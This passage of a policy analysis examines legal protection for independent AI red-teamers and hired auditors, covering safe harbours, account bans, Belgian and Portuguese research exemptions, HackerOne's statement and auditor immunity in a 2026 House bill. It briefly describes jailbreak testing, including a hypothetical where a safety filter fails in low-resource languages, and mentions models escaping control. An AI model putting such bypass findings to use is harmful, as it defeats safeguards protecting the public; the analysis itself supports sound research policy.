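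A developer's promise not to sue would not protect critics from some recent forms of pressure. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor speech. A federal judge temporarily blocked Ahmed's detention. The three people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, in the dispute over contacts with outside evaluators, were employees, so a law covering only testers and auditors would not have protected them.

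### Secrets, published criticism and illegal material

Hired auditors see trade secrets and normally sign confidentiality agreements. An auditor who publishes a confidential finding without consent could face a court order against publication and a claim for damages, under both the contract and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. An outsider is safer because examining a product lawfully to work out how it behaves is not an improper means of learning a secret, though lying to get access can be. The Act also protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection does not cover an auditor who wants to tell the public about a danger that breaks no law.

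Anyone who publishes criticism risks being sued for defamation. A large developer would probably have to prove that a statement was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly ignored it. A judgement such as METR's, that evidence did not adequately support a conclusion, is hard to challenge under that standard. Accusing a company of faking its results is much riskier. Even a successful defence can be expensive, so many states let defendants ask for early dismissal of lawsuits aimed at public criticism. California's law also makes the losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal costs, but it does not apply to federal claims such as those under the CFAA. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025) explains that since October 2025, defendants who lose such a request in a federal court in the Ninth Circuit cannot appeal immediately.

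A developer cannot waive other people's rights or the criminal law. If a tester publishes film images that a model reproduced, the film studio can sue, although the Copyright Office thought research of this kind was probably lawful. Testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children carries far more legal risk. Federal criminal law covers computer-generated sexual images that look like photographs of real children, and it has no exception for research. Someone with fewer than three images who promptly destroys or reports them has a defence, but a thorough test could easily produce more. Hired auditors face the same risk as outsiders. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run such tests lawfully.

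### Britain and Portugal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing that one has no authority to do so, even without bypassing a security measure. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act gives companies no right to sue for damages, but it has no defence for research in the public interest, so a tester who breaks it has to rely on prosecutors choosing not to bring a case. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for security researchers.

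Portugal wrote an exemption for security researchers into its cybercrime law the same month. They are not punished for unauthorised access if they set out only to find and report vulnerabilities, do no more than they need to, and make no money from it beyond their normal pay. They must promptly inform the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and delete any data they obtained within ten days of the repair. Techniques such as phishing and overloading a service remain forbidden. Testers can therefore check in advance whether a plan is lawful, instead of having to hope that nobody prosecutes, as they do in Britain. But the exemption covers security vulnerabilities, so it does little to protect someone who tests a model for discrimination.

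### Whether fear of reprisal stops research

The Copyright Office found no specific case in which section 1201 had stopped research, although supporters of the exemption had every reason to present one. The NTIA was more willing to accept academics' statements that they felt deterred. One team cut short its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. The researchers attributed this to the bans and did not say that fear of a lawsuit had kept them from getting around them. The same team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

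Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions with other researchers, and acknowledged that these left out people who had been too worried to start, which could hide the worst of the problem. But they were also campaigning for protection when they collected the accounts, which could have led them to overstate it. They noticed that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's downloadable models, which nobody can ban a researcher from running at home, and on OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. Fear of bans would produce that pattern, but so would the popularity of those models and the deeper access that downloading allows.

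In a survey that the NTIA published in 2016, 60% of security researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The answers were about reporting conventional software flaws, and what people say they might do is weaker evidence than what they did.

Good evidence shows that account bans interrupt and narrow AI research, but the evidence that fear of being sued or prosecuted stops it is much weaker. Abandoned projects are rarely documented, so the shortage of examples does not prove that legal fear is rare. Even if legal fear is common, a promise not to sue would not have restored the Ad Observatory's access to Facebook or Southen's accounts at Midjourney.

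## Drafting a safe harbour for independent testers

Southen needed his accounts back as well as protection from a lawsuit. In March 2024 he, Longpre and their co-authors asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect testers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts.

### The 2024 proposal

Under the legal promise, a company would not sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research within its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, waive any terms of service that forbid the tests, and not bring claims under section 1201 of the DMCA. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

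Under the technical promise, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would not restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. Independent reviewers would assess applications for access. Researchers who lost an account could appeal, and the company would restore any account it had penalised for good-faith work.

The proposal offers two ways to organise the review. In one, companies let universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide who gets access, as Meta did when the University of Michigan acted as intermediary for research on its users' data. Each institution would have its own keys to the model and be responsible for their misuse. In the other, companies decide for themselves but publish their criteria and allow appeals. A researcher would register a plan in advance, giving their institution, account key, timetable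 and the forbidden topics they intended to test. When the company's monitoring flagged the account, staff would check it against the plan. If they still suspended it, the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had opened to testing, and would not harm users, disrupt services or destroy data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

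More than 350 people signed an open letter making the same two requests. According to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), the signatories asked for a legal safe harbour that would "indemnify" researchers. Lawyers normally use that word to mean a promise to cover someone's losses. The model promise in the paper includes no payment, so a drafter who wants companies to cover a tester's legal costs has to add that explicitly.

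### What companies did next

When they wrote the proposal, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. Cohere came close to allowing the research, because it permitted deliberate stress testing if the tester reported harmful output immediately. They also emailed OpenAI to ask how its policy applied to research, but got no reply.

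OpenAI's extension of its safe harbour to model safety research was the most direct response. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), written by three of the proposal's lead authors and their colleagues, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, although it relied on the previous year's review. It also noted that many AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, and kept the promise unevenly.

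In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group of co-authors followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard forms for reporting flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include a safe harbour, and a shared system to pass reports to everyone affected. That system is for testers in the position Carlini described, who do not know whom to tell about a flaw that affects many companies. Longpre (2024) had pointed out in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that these testers had to track down individual employees at each company.

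Companies have since paid for more kinds of findings, but they still largely choose who may test their systems, and outsiders have no right to a bounty. In 2026 OpenAI opened a bounty for safety and abuse problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It also doubled the reward for a "universal jailbreak" in its biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000, but it selects that programme's participants from applicants. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), OpenAI also commissions work from its own network of vetted testers, some of whom contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

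In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that any of its customers can adopt. An organisation that adopts it promises to exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service, to take no legal action over the research and not to report the researcher. The statement has some gaps, but it is the most useful existing text for a drafter to start from.

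### A promise or a statute

A company can make a safe-harbour promise in a day, and the promise can cover forms of testing that no legislature has considered. But it binds only that company. Woolslayer (2025), HackerOne's policy counsel, writes in *A Safer Future for Security Research* that without supportive national laws, researchers remain exposed to legal action by anyone who has not made such a promise.

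A company may also want to withdraw protection it has granted. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default, but customers have to choose the AI version. Once they have, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off, and HackerOne says a company may not withdraw protection from research it already covers. But the wording protects research "reported to us while this program is active", so a researcher could lose protection if the company closed its programme halfway through a test.

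Belgium and Portugal have put protection for security researchers into law, and no company can withdraw it. Belgium's framework, which dates from February 2023, shields researchers from criminal and civil liability if they follow a reporting procedure run by the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority. Portugal's exemption took effect on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). The Belgian law covers only systems in Belgium, so a researcher in Ghent who tests a chatbot running in an American data centre may still be subject to American law.

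A legislature could also require large developers to publish a safe harbour with certain minimum terms, and let testers enforce it in court. Protection would then depend on the developer rather than on where its computers are.

### Who gets protection

Most of these models protect anyone who behaves properly, whatever their credentials. Any person or organisation can use the Belgian procedure, even anonymously. HackerOne's wording doesn't require testers to have a particular status either.

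The technical half of the 2024 proposal is narrower. In its sketch of an appeals system, a company deciding whether to spare a flagged account would ask whether the account holder belonged to a recognised academic or research institution. Southen has no such affiliation and would fail that test. A drafter could let an institution vouch for outsiders, or accept a record of past reports instead of an affiliation.

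Payment is another difficulty, because accounts of Portugal's law differ on what testers may earn. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* (2025) gives the limit as normal professional pay, while Woolslayer describes a ban on improper gain. The difference would matter to a freelance tester hoping for a bounty. The Belgian guidance avoids the problem by allowing any reward agreed beforehand.

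The Belgian rules also let people who learn of a vulnerability through their job report what is necessary to the Centre without breaching professional secrecy. A hired auditor could use this protection to tell the Centre, but not the public.

Under Britain's plan for testing whether models produce sexual images of children, the government would choose the testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations. A list of approved testers suits material that is illegal to possess, but for ordinary testing it would let the government, or whoever drew up the list, leave out critics.

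### What good faith means and who decides

HackerOne's statement defines good-faith AI research as testing a system for a potential "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. Its examples of conduct that may fall outside this definition include withholding findings until the company pays and copying the system to build a competing product.

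A definition gives testers little protection if the company alone applies it, as Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to do. HackerOne says a company should not decide by itself and that the two sides should look to common practice if they disagree, but it names nobody to settle any remaining dispute. In Belgium, the Centre reviews whether a researcher met the conditions, but only the courts can decide.

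Testers need to know in advance whether they are protected, so specific conditions are better than a general test of motive. A researcher can check a plan against a condition like "Do not retain other people's data" before starting. The rule could also require the company to prove bad faith, because otherwise a tester would have to pay a lawyer to prove their good intentions.

### Which laws to switch off

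The 2024 proposal names the CFAA, the DMCA and the company's own terms. HackerOne's promise to take no legal action is wider, but it applies to "accessing or using" an AI system. Publishing the results is a different act, so a company could argue that it could still sue for defamation. X's lawsuit over CCDH's reports shows that a company may sue over published research. A careful drafter would therefore protect both the research and the publication of its results.

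Many AI products run on another company's model. If a bank adopts HackerOne's safe-harbour wording for a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, the bank cannot authorise tests of OpenAI's systems, as HackerOne states. Testers of such products need a promise from both companies.

Only a legislature can exempt testers from criminal liability. Belgian law lists the offences it excuses by article, including unauthorised access, copying data, possessing hacking tools, intercepting communications and breaking a contractual duty of confidentiality. The exemption covers only researchers who did no more than was necessary and proportionate to show the flaw. Data protection law still applies, so a tester who collects personal data has the same duties as anyone else who handles it.

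### How long a finding has to wait

Under the Belgian rules, a researcher who finds a possible vulnerability must send a short notice to the system's owner and to the Centre within 24 hours, and a full description within 72 hours. A researcher who misses either deadline loses the legal protection. The researcher may not publish details that identify the organisation or the flaw without the Centre's consent, but may assume consent if the Centre does not answer a formal request within 90 days.

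These rules suit a security flaw in a hospital's network, where early publication helps criminals. They work badly for a false audit claim, because readers keep trusting the report until the finding is published. A tester could disclose the failure without the method. For example, "The filter described in this audit fails in some languages" warns readers and gives an attacker little to work with. A drafter could allow such a statement after a short period and require the prompts to stay confidential for 90 days. The Belgian rule does roughly the opposite, because it lets the researcher discuss a type of vulnerability in general terms but not name the organisation.

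Having no rule on what researchers can publish also harms disclosure. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers who were unsure sometimes shared results only with a few close contacts. Longpre said in his talk that others rush to post on social media before a rival does.

### Bias and other faults outside security

A researcher who shows that a hiring model marks down older applicants has found a fault, but not one that a hacker could exploit. The Belgian law does not cover this researcher because it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Portugal's law does not cover the researcher either.

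HackerOne's phrase "unintended outcome" should cover most biased results. But the research must serve mainly to protect the system or "those who use such AI system", and the user of a hiring tool is the employer, not the rejected applicant. The word "unintended" could also be read to exclude behaviour the developer designed on purpose, such as a shopping assistant favouring its owner's products. The 2024 proposal avoids both problems by covering any flaw in the system. A statute could do the same by protecting research into harm to any person, whether or not the developer intended it.

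### Protecting the tester or the access

HackerOne's text contains no explicit promise about accounts. A company that has waived its terms for a piece of research should not close the researcher's account for breaking them, but it may close the account on other grounds, or its automatic systems may close it before anyone checks.

European law contains two models of protected access. The Digital Services Act gives researchers who meet certain conditions a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. They can get public data directly from the company, while national regulators vet requests for internal data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers to collect that data themselves. The fine shows that a regulator can enforce a right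 of access against a company that resists. But the right covers only data about a service and does not entitle anyone to send hostile prompts to a model.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what AI testers need. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give enough independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to take legal or technical action against them in retaliation for their findings. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings as a threat. A developer can normally delay publication of the findings for at most 30 business days. But developers set the criteria for admitting evaluators, so the code does not protect a critic they turn away. It also does not cover Meta, which declined to sign it.

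| Model | Who gets protection | Faults outside security | Account bans | Wait before publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Anyone who follows the rules; accounts mainly at recognised institutions | Yes | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, with appeals | Usually 90 days |
| HackerOne, 2026 | Anyone testing the adopter's own systems | Mostly | No explicit promise | None set in the statement |
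| Belgium | Anyone testing systems in Belgium | No | No promise | Until the Centre consents, or 90 days of silence |
| Portugal | Researchers who do not seek improper gain | No | No promise | Prompt report to the authorities; data stays secret |
| EU code | Evaluators whom the developer admits | Yes, for large-scale risks | No technical retaliation | Up to 30 business days, longer in exceptional cases |

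### One finding, with and without protection

Suppose a published audit says a chatbot's filter blocks requests for help making toxic gas in every language the chatbot supports, but a linguist suspects the filter is weak in languages with little text online. Outside researchers did find this kind of weakness in OpenAI's GPT-4.

With no protection, she sends 30 prompts in one such language and gets dangerous answers to 12 of them before an automatic system suspends her account. The company then writes to tell her to stay away, so opening another account could expose her to a claim under the CFAA. She has no way to test other languages. If she publishes, the company can say that her sample is small and that it has fixed the problem, which she cannot check. If she is cautious, she tells a few colleagues, and readers go on trusting the audit.

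If the company has made only the legal promise, she can publish the 12 answers without fearing that it will sue her, but the evidence is still thin and her account remains closed.

With both promises in place, she registers her plan before she starts testing. When the system flags her account, an employee finds the plan and leaves the account open. She tests eight languages, finds that the filter fails in three, and reports it. The company has 90 days to fix the fault or show that she is wrong, perhaps because she tested a different version. She can then test the fix and publish a result that others can repeat.

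The Belgian law would probably give her little help unless the system was in Belgium. The outcome under the EU code depends on whether the developer had admitted her as an evaluator. None of these protections requires anyone to correct the audit report, so readers who never see her article will still believe it.

### Objections and replies

Companies worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people did, which a court or reviewer can check afterwards, and that illegal conduct remains illegal. This is convincing for the promise not to sue but less so for the promise not to suspend accounts, because a criminal who gets instructions for a weapon will already have them by the time a reviewer rejects the claim to be a researcher. Advance registration reduces that risk. A drafter could also exclude the most dangerous topics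 from the general rule and leave them to vetted testers, but independent testers would then be least able to check the claims that matter most.

Published findings can also help attackers. The 90-day disclosure period gives a developer time to repair a fault, but some weaknesses in AI models have no quick repair and may remain when the period ends. The proposal acknowledges a tension between admitting more researchers and making sure that all of them keep secrets. Publishing the failure without the working prompts would reduce the harm, but it would make the test harder for other researchers to repeat.

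Small developers may struggle to handle the reports. Google pays security engineers to sort the submissions to its bounty programmes, and according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), a study of Google's own records, most reports do not lead to any product bug. Sorting so many unproductive reports would be expensive for a small company. But a promise not to sue requires almost no staff, so a law could require it of every developer and require only the largest to review applications and hear appeals. A shared review body would spread the cost further.

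Critics of voluntary schemes argue that a company will withdraw its promise when a finding seriously damages it. A tester who had relied on the promise could ask a court to enforce it, but would have to pay for the case. Drafters can require a notice period before any withdrawal and state that the promise continues to cover work already under way.

### Whether protection produces more findings

There is good evidence that inviting outsiders to test software produces findings. Google's programmes paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* reports that Google received more high-value bugs after it raised its rewards in July 2024. But outside researchers already had permission to test, so the increase does not show what permission alone would add.

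Bug hunters have mixed views on legal protection. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), few participants mentioned a safe harbour when asked to list what they valued, but they placed it fairly high when ranking a given list. Eight people recalled legal action against hunters, but participants ranked legal threats as the second least important challenge, and five interviewees did not think a safe harbour was essential. One reason may be that most of them worked in programmes that already offered one. The study also could not reach people who had been too afraid to start.

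Figures from the countries with statutes are no clearer. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Annual Report 2023* counts 98 coordinated disclosures in the year the law took effect but gives no earlier figure. Belgian officials received 96 reports from a government hacking contest in 2025, up from 84 in 2024, according to Belga News Agency's *Ethical hackers expose record number of public service vulnerabilities* (2025). The contestants were invited, so the increase cannot be credited to the law.

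For AI, the best available test would compare how findings about companies change after they adopt a safe harbour with how findings change over the same period at similar companies that did not adopt one. A legislature could make this easier by requiring developers to publish how many reports they receive and how many researchers' accounts they suspend, starting a year before the protection begins.

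## Deciding whether hired auditors should be immune from lawsuits

Hired auditors would get a different kind of protection than independent testers. Section 5(q) of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give auditor immunity to licensed IVOs, which would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate.

### What section 5(q) covers

Nobody could sue an IVO, under federal or state law, for losses arising from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed while licensed. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage, through causes such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

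The only exception is a claim for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. A family that lost its home but escaped unhurt would have no claim, even if the IVO's misconduct was wilful. Claimants would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" used in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's documents until a judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss.

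Wilful misconduct has three parts, and a claimant must prove all of them. The IVO must have acted:

- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knowingly, without legal or factual justification;
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

An auditor who signs a favourable report after reading half the test results is at worst reckless, and recklessness does not meet the standard. An auditor who hides a serious finding to keep a client comes closer to meeting it. But the third part requires harm to be highly likely, and catastrophes are usually unlikely even when safeguards are bad. If the auditor knew that the hidden fault carried a 5% chance of disaster, its lawyers could argue that this part was not met.

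An IVO that acted consistently with its duties under the section, and with the regulations, guidelines and recommendations that apply to it, would not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct, so the judge could end the case without a trial.

The immunity also has some odd limits. If an incident killed 20 people, a court might decide that no catastrophic risk had come about, and the families could try to sue the IVO for ordinary carelessness, but they could not if it had killed 60. The bill also requires separate compliance audits, but the auditors who do them need no licence and get no immunity. An IVO may subcontract part of its work to a specialist, who takes on the IVO's duties for that part, but the bill does not make clear whether the specialist also gets immunity.

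### Wording from a pandemic law

The drafters took much of this from the U.S. Code's *§ 247d–6d*, part of the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act). That law protects companies and health workers who make, distribute or give vaccines, drugs and devices in a public health emergency, and the health secretary used it for COVID-19. Both texts make the protected party "immune from suit and liability under Federal and State law", with the same sole exception and standard of proof. The bill also takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the older law. In 2021 Trial Magazine, a publication for trial lawyers, wrote that most claims were unlikely to meet the PREP Act's exception.

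When the secretary declares an emergency under the PREP Act, the law grants immunity but also sets up a fund to compensate people whom a covered product directly injures, without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. The FRONTIER Act has no such fund. The PREP Act's immunity also applies only to the products and period named in the declaration, whereas an IVO's immunity would be permanent.

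The two laws also differ on the defence of having followed official guidance. Under the PREP Act, health workers can use this defence only if the authorities learn of a relevant death or serious injury within seven days of the worker discovering it. Section 5(q) drops this condition. The omission matters less because another part of the bill gives IVOs seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and an IVO that broke that rule would lose the defence.

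Under the June 2026 discussion draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a licensed IVO would have checked both a developer's compliance and the adequacy of its safeguards. The July bill gave the compliance work to unlicensed auditors, which is why the immunity doesn't cover them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, covers the licensing of IVOs and the penalties for developers but omits the immunity, so readers who rely on it could miss that provision.

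### The case for immunity

An auditor might have to pay for losses far larger than its fee. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster for which a court would hold the IVO 5% responsible. Its $500 million share would average out to $500,000 a year, a tenth of the fee, but few auditors could pay $500 million at once, and an insurer might not cover that much. If the developer had collapsed and the court could make the IVO pay for everything, the average cost would be $10 million a year, twice the fee.

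In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make accountants liable for carelessness to everyone who relied on their work. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

There are also few AI auditors. Four industry groups described the field as "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). If the threat of ruinous lawsuits keeps firms out, developers may be unable to find an auditor when the law requires them to hire one. But the same groups wanted auditors to face legal consequences for negligence, and section 5(q) would largely rule those out for the worst disasters.

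Supporters can also argue that immune auditors will write more frankly, because their doubts could not be used against them in court. This argument is weaker, because the IVO's immunity covers losses from a catastrophe. It would protect an auditor that passed a dangerous model, but it would not stop a developer from suing over sales it lost because of an unfavourable report.

### The case against

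Lawsuits by victims mostly punish auditors for passing developers that should have failed. People injured after such a pass have a reason to sue the auditor. If the auditor instead fails the developer, either no catastrophe follows and nobody is injured, or one does and the auditor has a good defence because it gave a warning. Immunity from these lawsuits therefore makes it less risky for auditors to pass a doubtful developer.

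Suppose immunity leads the strict auditor described earlier to pass 98% of sound developers instead of 95%, and 30% of unsound ones instead of 20%. The probability that a developer with a pass is sound then falls from 0.92 to 0.88, which is still much higher than the 0.70 that readers start with if no auditor will take the job. So the choice depends largely on whether auditors would refuse the work without immunity, and nobody has shown that they would.

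Immunity would also give injured people one fewer party to sue. American courts have sometimes let them sue those who vouched for a product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a claim by a woman who said she had slipped in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal of approval. Losing the right to sue the auditor would matter less where the developer can pay damages. The FRONTIER Act leaves developers open to lawsuits, and those that must hire an IVO have had more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. But if a disaster bankrupted the developer, victims could not turn to the auditor for compensation.

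Even with immunity, the government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the required level of safety, unless the IVO had reported the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This rule is stricter than negligence law in one respect, because an IVO could lose its licence without having been careless. However, if only two or three IVOs exist, officials may hesitate to revoke a licence.

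The bill also bans IVOs from knowingly making material misstatements or omissions, but its fines for breaking the assessment rules apply only to developers. An IVO that lied could still lose its licence and might face prosecution, because other laws make it a crime to lie to a federal agency. Protecting its reputation is another reason for an IVO to be careful, though that did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

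### What happened when accountants' liability fell

American accountants made a similar argument in the early 1990s. The six largest firms reported that lawsuits cost them $477 million in 1991, or 9% of their American accounting and auditing revenue. Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh largest, had gone bankrupt in 1990 while facing many lawsuits. In 1995, Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. It required investors to set out strong evidence of wrongdoing before they could demand documents, and it generally limited an auditor who had not knowingly broken the law to paying its own share of the loss. Investors could still sue reckless auditors, so the reform was much milder than section 5(q).

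Auditors are supposed to warn readers when they seriously doubt that a company can survive the next year, so a report without that warning just before a bankruptcy is something like a false pass. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (2001), by Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan, compared companies that went bankrupt before and after the reform and found that auditors had become less likely to give the warning. The study had no comparison group that the reform left untouched, so some of the change could come from the economic boom of the late 1990s, or from a 1994 Supreme Court ruling that had already stopped investors from suing auditors for merely assisting someone else's fraud.

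Other studies point in different directions:

- **Britain:** Clive Lennox and Bing Li, in *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability* (2012), studied firms that became limited liability partnerships. The change protected the partners' own savings, and Lennox and Li found no evidence that audits got worse. But clients could still sue the firms.
- **China:** Michael Firth, Phyllis Mo and Raymond Wong (2012) found that audit firms whose partners had unlimited liability were more likely than limited companies to qualify their reports on financially troubled clients.
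- **United States:** Lennox and Li (2014) found that clients' accounts contained fewer misstatements after someone had sued their audit firm.

These results suggest that auditors respond to the threat of a lawsuit, but that reducing that threat modestly may do little harm. None of the studies tested anything close to complete immunity.

Several European countries cap what auditors owe in damages. Germany limited an auditor's liability for a careless audit of a listed company to €4 million. In 2020 the payments company Wirecard collapsed after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold could not be found, although the accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. In 2021 the German parliament decided, after decades with such a cap, that it was too generous, so it raised the cap to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. One scandal does not show that the low cap made EY careless.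 The cap had not brought in many new firms, and the four largest accounting firms still audited nearly all of Germany's biggest listed companies. If the same is true of AI, immunity might do little to increase the supply of auditors, since expertise and access to AI systems may be harder to get than protection from lawsuits.

### Alternatives to immunity

The $10 billion disaster shows how much the possible rules differ. In the table, the IVO is 5% responsible and charges $5 million a year.

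| Rule | Most the IVO would pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for the whole loss if the developer cannot pay | $10 billion | Few auditors would accept the work |
| Proportionate liability | $500 million | Still more than most auditors could pay |
| Cap at ten times the annual fee | $50 million | Covers little of the victims' loss |
| Immunity only for faults the IVO reported | Nothing for those faults; otherwise up to $10 billion | Leaves the ruinous risk of a missed fault |
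| Section 5(q) | Nothing, unless wilful misconduct is proved | A careless false pass costs nothing in court |

Under proportionate liability, an auditor pays only for its own share of the blame. The 1995 reform softened this rule for investors when another defendant could not pay. Auditors then had to cover part of the missing money, and small investors who had lost a large part of their savings could recover in full from any defendant. A drafter could give people with serious injuries the same right to full recovery.

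Capped liability is easier to insure than unlimited liability. The cap could be a multiple of the audit fee, so that an auditor who earns more from a client also risks more, and lawmakers could remove it in cases of recklessness. They could then require IVOs to carry insurance up to the cap, which would guarantee some money to pay victims. Insurers would also have a reason to ask how an IVO works before covering it. Under a similar system in American nuclear law, power companies must buy about $500 million of insurance for each site and contribute to a much larger shared pool after a serious accident. Insurers would find it difficult to price cover for AI auditors because they have no record of past disasters.

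Immunity for adverse findings would protect an auditor who reports a fault in good faith from lawsuits by the developer and by people the fault later injures. This is the best way to address auditors' fear of reporting candidly, because it protects them when they disclose a problem but leaves them liable for hiding one. The bill's licensing rules already make a similar distinction by sparing an IVO that reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. An auditor could abuse the protection by listing every conceivable fault, so it should cover only specific findings that reach the regulator and appear in the report's main conclusions.

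Even uncapped liability can fail to make extra care financially worthwhile for an auditor. If a more careful audit costs an extra $600,000 and eliminates the one-in-a-thousand risk, it saves an IVO with proportionate liability only $500,000 a year on average. Some auditors would take the extra care anyway to avoid ruin, but others would not, which is a reason to keep strict licensing whatever the rule on lawsuits.

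The evidence favours a cap on auditors' liability, compulsory insurance and protection for reported faults over the immunity in section 5(q). If lawmakers still think auditors will not come forward without full immunity, they could add a compensation fund paid for by developers and let the immunity expire after a few years. The bill requires a yearly government report on how many IVOs there are and what keeps others out, which would help Congress decide whether to renew the immunity.

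### Why California dropped its developer safe harbour

California's SB 813 began with a safe harbour for the audited developer rather than the auditor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, in which the state attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a model or application was certified when an injury occurred, its developer would have had a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

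The defence would have protected companies that used a certified system as well as those that built it. The committee's staff imagined a company that noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but put the cars on the road anyway, and one of them killed a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued either the company or the developer. The staff also warned of a race to the bottom, because certifiers competing for clients would have had a reason to lower their standards, and clients would have gained protection from lawsuits along with the certificate.

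Supporters of the bill, including a group of academics, saw it as a flexible way to set standards for a technology that changes too quickly for ordinary regulation. Its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and takes no money from AI companies. But Fathom had its own interest in the bill because, as it told the committee, it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers. In 2026 it also welcomed the FRONTIER Act.

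After the objections, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version of the bill, dated 1 May. The presumption was much weaker than it sounds, because an injured person could overcome it with admissible evidence to the contrary, and someone suing for negligence normally needs evidence of carelessness anyway.

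By January 2026, the list of provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included even this, although the estimate of court costs still mentioned it. In July McNerney agreed to an amendment with a different rule, and the governor signed the bill on 9 September. Under section 8898.4(b) of the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The law does not require audits, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

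The enacted rule is close to what courts would probably have done anyway. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 version, pointed out that a company can already argue that following a good standard shows it took reasonable care. Under the enacted rule, a developer can show the jury a favourable audit, and the injured person can show that the auditor was lenient or looked at the wrong thing. This gives a developer much less reason to look for a lenient auditor than a complete defence would.

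The clause makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant but doesn't mention the audit's scope or result. A jury that heard only that an audit took place would know even less than the employers who read HireVue's press release. A drafter copying the California rule should also require a party relying on an audit to give the other side the full report, including who paid for it and what the auditor could not examine.

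## What compulsory AI audits have produced so far

California's new law does not require developers to get audits, while New York City requires them for employers that use hiring software and the European Union requires them for the largest online platforms. Neither legislature had frontier developers in mind, but their laws provide the longest record of what happens when companies must buy audits of their algorithms.

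### New York City's audits of hiring tools

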